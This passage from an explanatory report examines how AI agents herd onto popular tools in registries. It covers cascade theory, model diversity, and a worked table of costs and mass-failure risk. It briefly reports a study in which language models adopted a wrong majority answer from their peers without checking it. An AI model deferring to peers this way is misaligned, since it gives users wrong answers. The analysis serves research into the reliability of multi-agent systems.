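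Publishers have little reason to drop the praise themselves. In Wang's model of a two-tool registry, a publisher gains by adding praise whatever its rival does, but if both add it, their shares are equal again and both have paid for it. The registry would therefore have to remove the sales text for everyone. It would also have to check the fields, since a publisher can enter a false limit as easily as a boast. Wang did not test such checks or a whole registry built this way. When several tools meet the request, the fields can't separate them, so position or popularity could still decide which one an agent picks.

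No one has tested ranking by measured quality with agents in a loop either. In theory, such a ranking makes the winner predictable but can send every agent to the same tool.

### Changing who makes the early choices

Hashemi and colleagues did not test mixed groups of models, so the closest evidence is about models making the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how different 38 models were by how poorly their answers compressed together. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen to be as different as possible by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The improvement is small, and it was measured on benchmark questions, not tool use.

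Combining programs has produced larger gains. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program. Single versions failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times on average, even though the versions shared some faults. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Ron and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Both methods also require several answers to every question, whereas an agent usually installs one tool.

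Labeling peers by model family can make a mixed population less conformist, even if the models' judgment doesn't differ. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models adopted a wrong majority's answer 13.3% of the time when their peers were unlabeled and 6.9% when the peers were labeled as GPT models, a different family from their own. A registry could show which models its installations came from. But the models in this test discounted their peers without checking the answer, so they might discount good advice too. The effect also largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

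To counter wrong cascades, the economist Banerjee proposed hiding others' choices from the first people to decide, so that their decisions would reflect their own information. Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, analyses forcing some people to decide early, and explains firms' promotions as a way to overcome herding. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* derives a more general rule, in which people lean somewhat against the popular option so that their choices reveal more of what they know.

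In the simple cascade model with private hints that are right 70% of the time, a cascade is correct about 75% of the time. If the first 11 choosers can't see one another's choices, each is right only 70% of the time, but their majority is right 92% of the time, and everyone after them can use it. Hiding the early choices therefore makes the first choosers slightly less accurate and later ones much more accurate.

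A registry could apply this by hiding the counts for a new kind of tool until it had, say, 1,000 installations. In the basic urn model with two equal tools, each would then finish with between about 46% and 54% of the market in 95% of worlds, instead of anywhere from 0% to 100%. No one has tried this with agents, and it may work less well with them, because the 11 hints in the cascade example are independent, whereas 11 copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The early group should therefore include different models, preferably ones that test the tools.

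### What a shared standard is worth

Every remedy that weakens the influence of popularity also discards information about appeal. In the song experiment, popularity and appeal stayed positively correlated in every population of agents, though sorting by popularity weakened the correlation in 11 of the 13 models.

The information can greatly help an agent that knows little. On questions that required factual recall, Hussain and Nielbo's models were right only 9.4% of the time alone. They corrected 94% of their mistakes when their peers were right, and kept 18% of their correct answers when their peers were wrong. By these figures, seeing the peers' answer would make a model more accurate as long as the peers were right more than about 8% of the time. This assumes that the peers' accuracy doesn't depend on the model's own, which is doubtful if they are copies of it. Still, an agent that knows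 only a tool's description may well be better off following the crowd.

Developers can also concentrate their testing on a shared standard, document it well and fix a fault once for everyone. Forced variety sends some agents to worse tools. In the ten groups of similar tools that Tang and colleagues examined closely, a security scanner flagged between 11% and 40% of the tools. Sampling evenly would send a similar share of agents to flagged tools unless the filter removed them first.

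How much variety is worthwhile depends on the difference in quality between the tools and on the harm a mass failure does. Suppose 1,000 agents each attempt one task a day and can choose among ten tools. The best tool completes 98% of tasks when it is running, and the other nine each complete 96%. Each tool is down for the whole day on 1% of days, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed on an average day | Agents that lose service if the best tool stops | Chance that half or more lose service on a given day |
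|---|---|---|---|
| All agents use the best tool | 970 | 1,000 | 1% (three or four days a year) |
| 40% use the best tool, and 30% use each of two others | 958 | 400 | 0.03% (one day in nine years) |
| Ten equal groups | 952 | 100 | 2.4 in 100 million |
| All use the best tool and switch to a second if it stops | 980 | 0, if the second works | 0.01% (one day in 27 years) |

Moving from one tool to three loses an average of about 12 tasks a day, or 4,300 a year, but prevents about 3.5 mass failures a year. That average already includes the tasks lost on days with mass failures, so spreading the agents is worthwhile only if each failure does further harm equivalent to more than about 1,200 tasks. That is unlikely if the agents summarise newsletters and the work can wait until the next day, but plausible if they handle emergency calls or payments. Most of the protection comes from the first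 few alternatives. Moving from three tools to ten loses another 6 tasks a day and prevents only about one mass failure every nine years, so each failure would have to do further harm equivalent to about 20,000 tasks to justify the move.

A fallback does better than either in this example, since agents use the best tool whenever it runs. But it depends on the two tools failing independently. If a supplier that both rely on causes a tenth of each tool's failures, the chance that both stop on the same day rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. As the variance formula showed, spreading agents over more tools can't remove the risk from a shared supplier either. Somebody also has to keep the second tool installed, tested and able to take on 1,000 agents at once. No published test appears to have measured how well agents switch to a fallback when a shared tool fails.

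A fallback also works only if the agent detects a problem. The harmful versions of LiteLLM stole passwords, and software that kept running normally would not have switched. If an attacker put similar code into the best tool, all 1,000 agents in the fallback arrangement would be exposed, compared with 400 in the arrangement with three tools.
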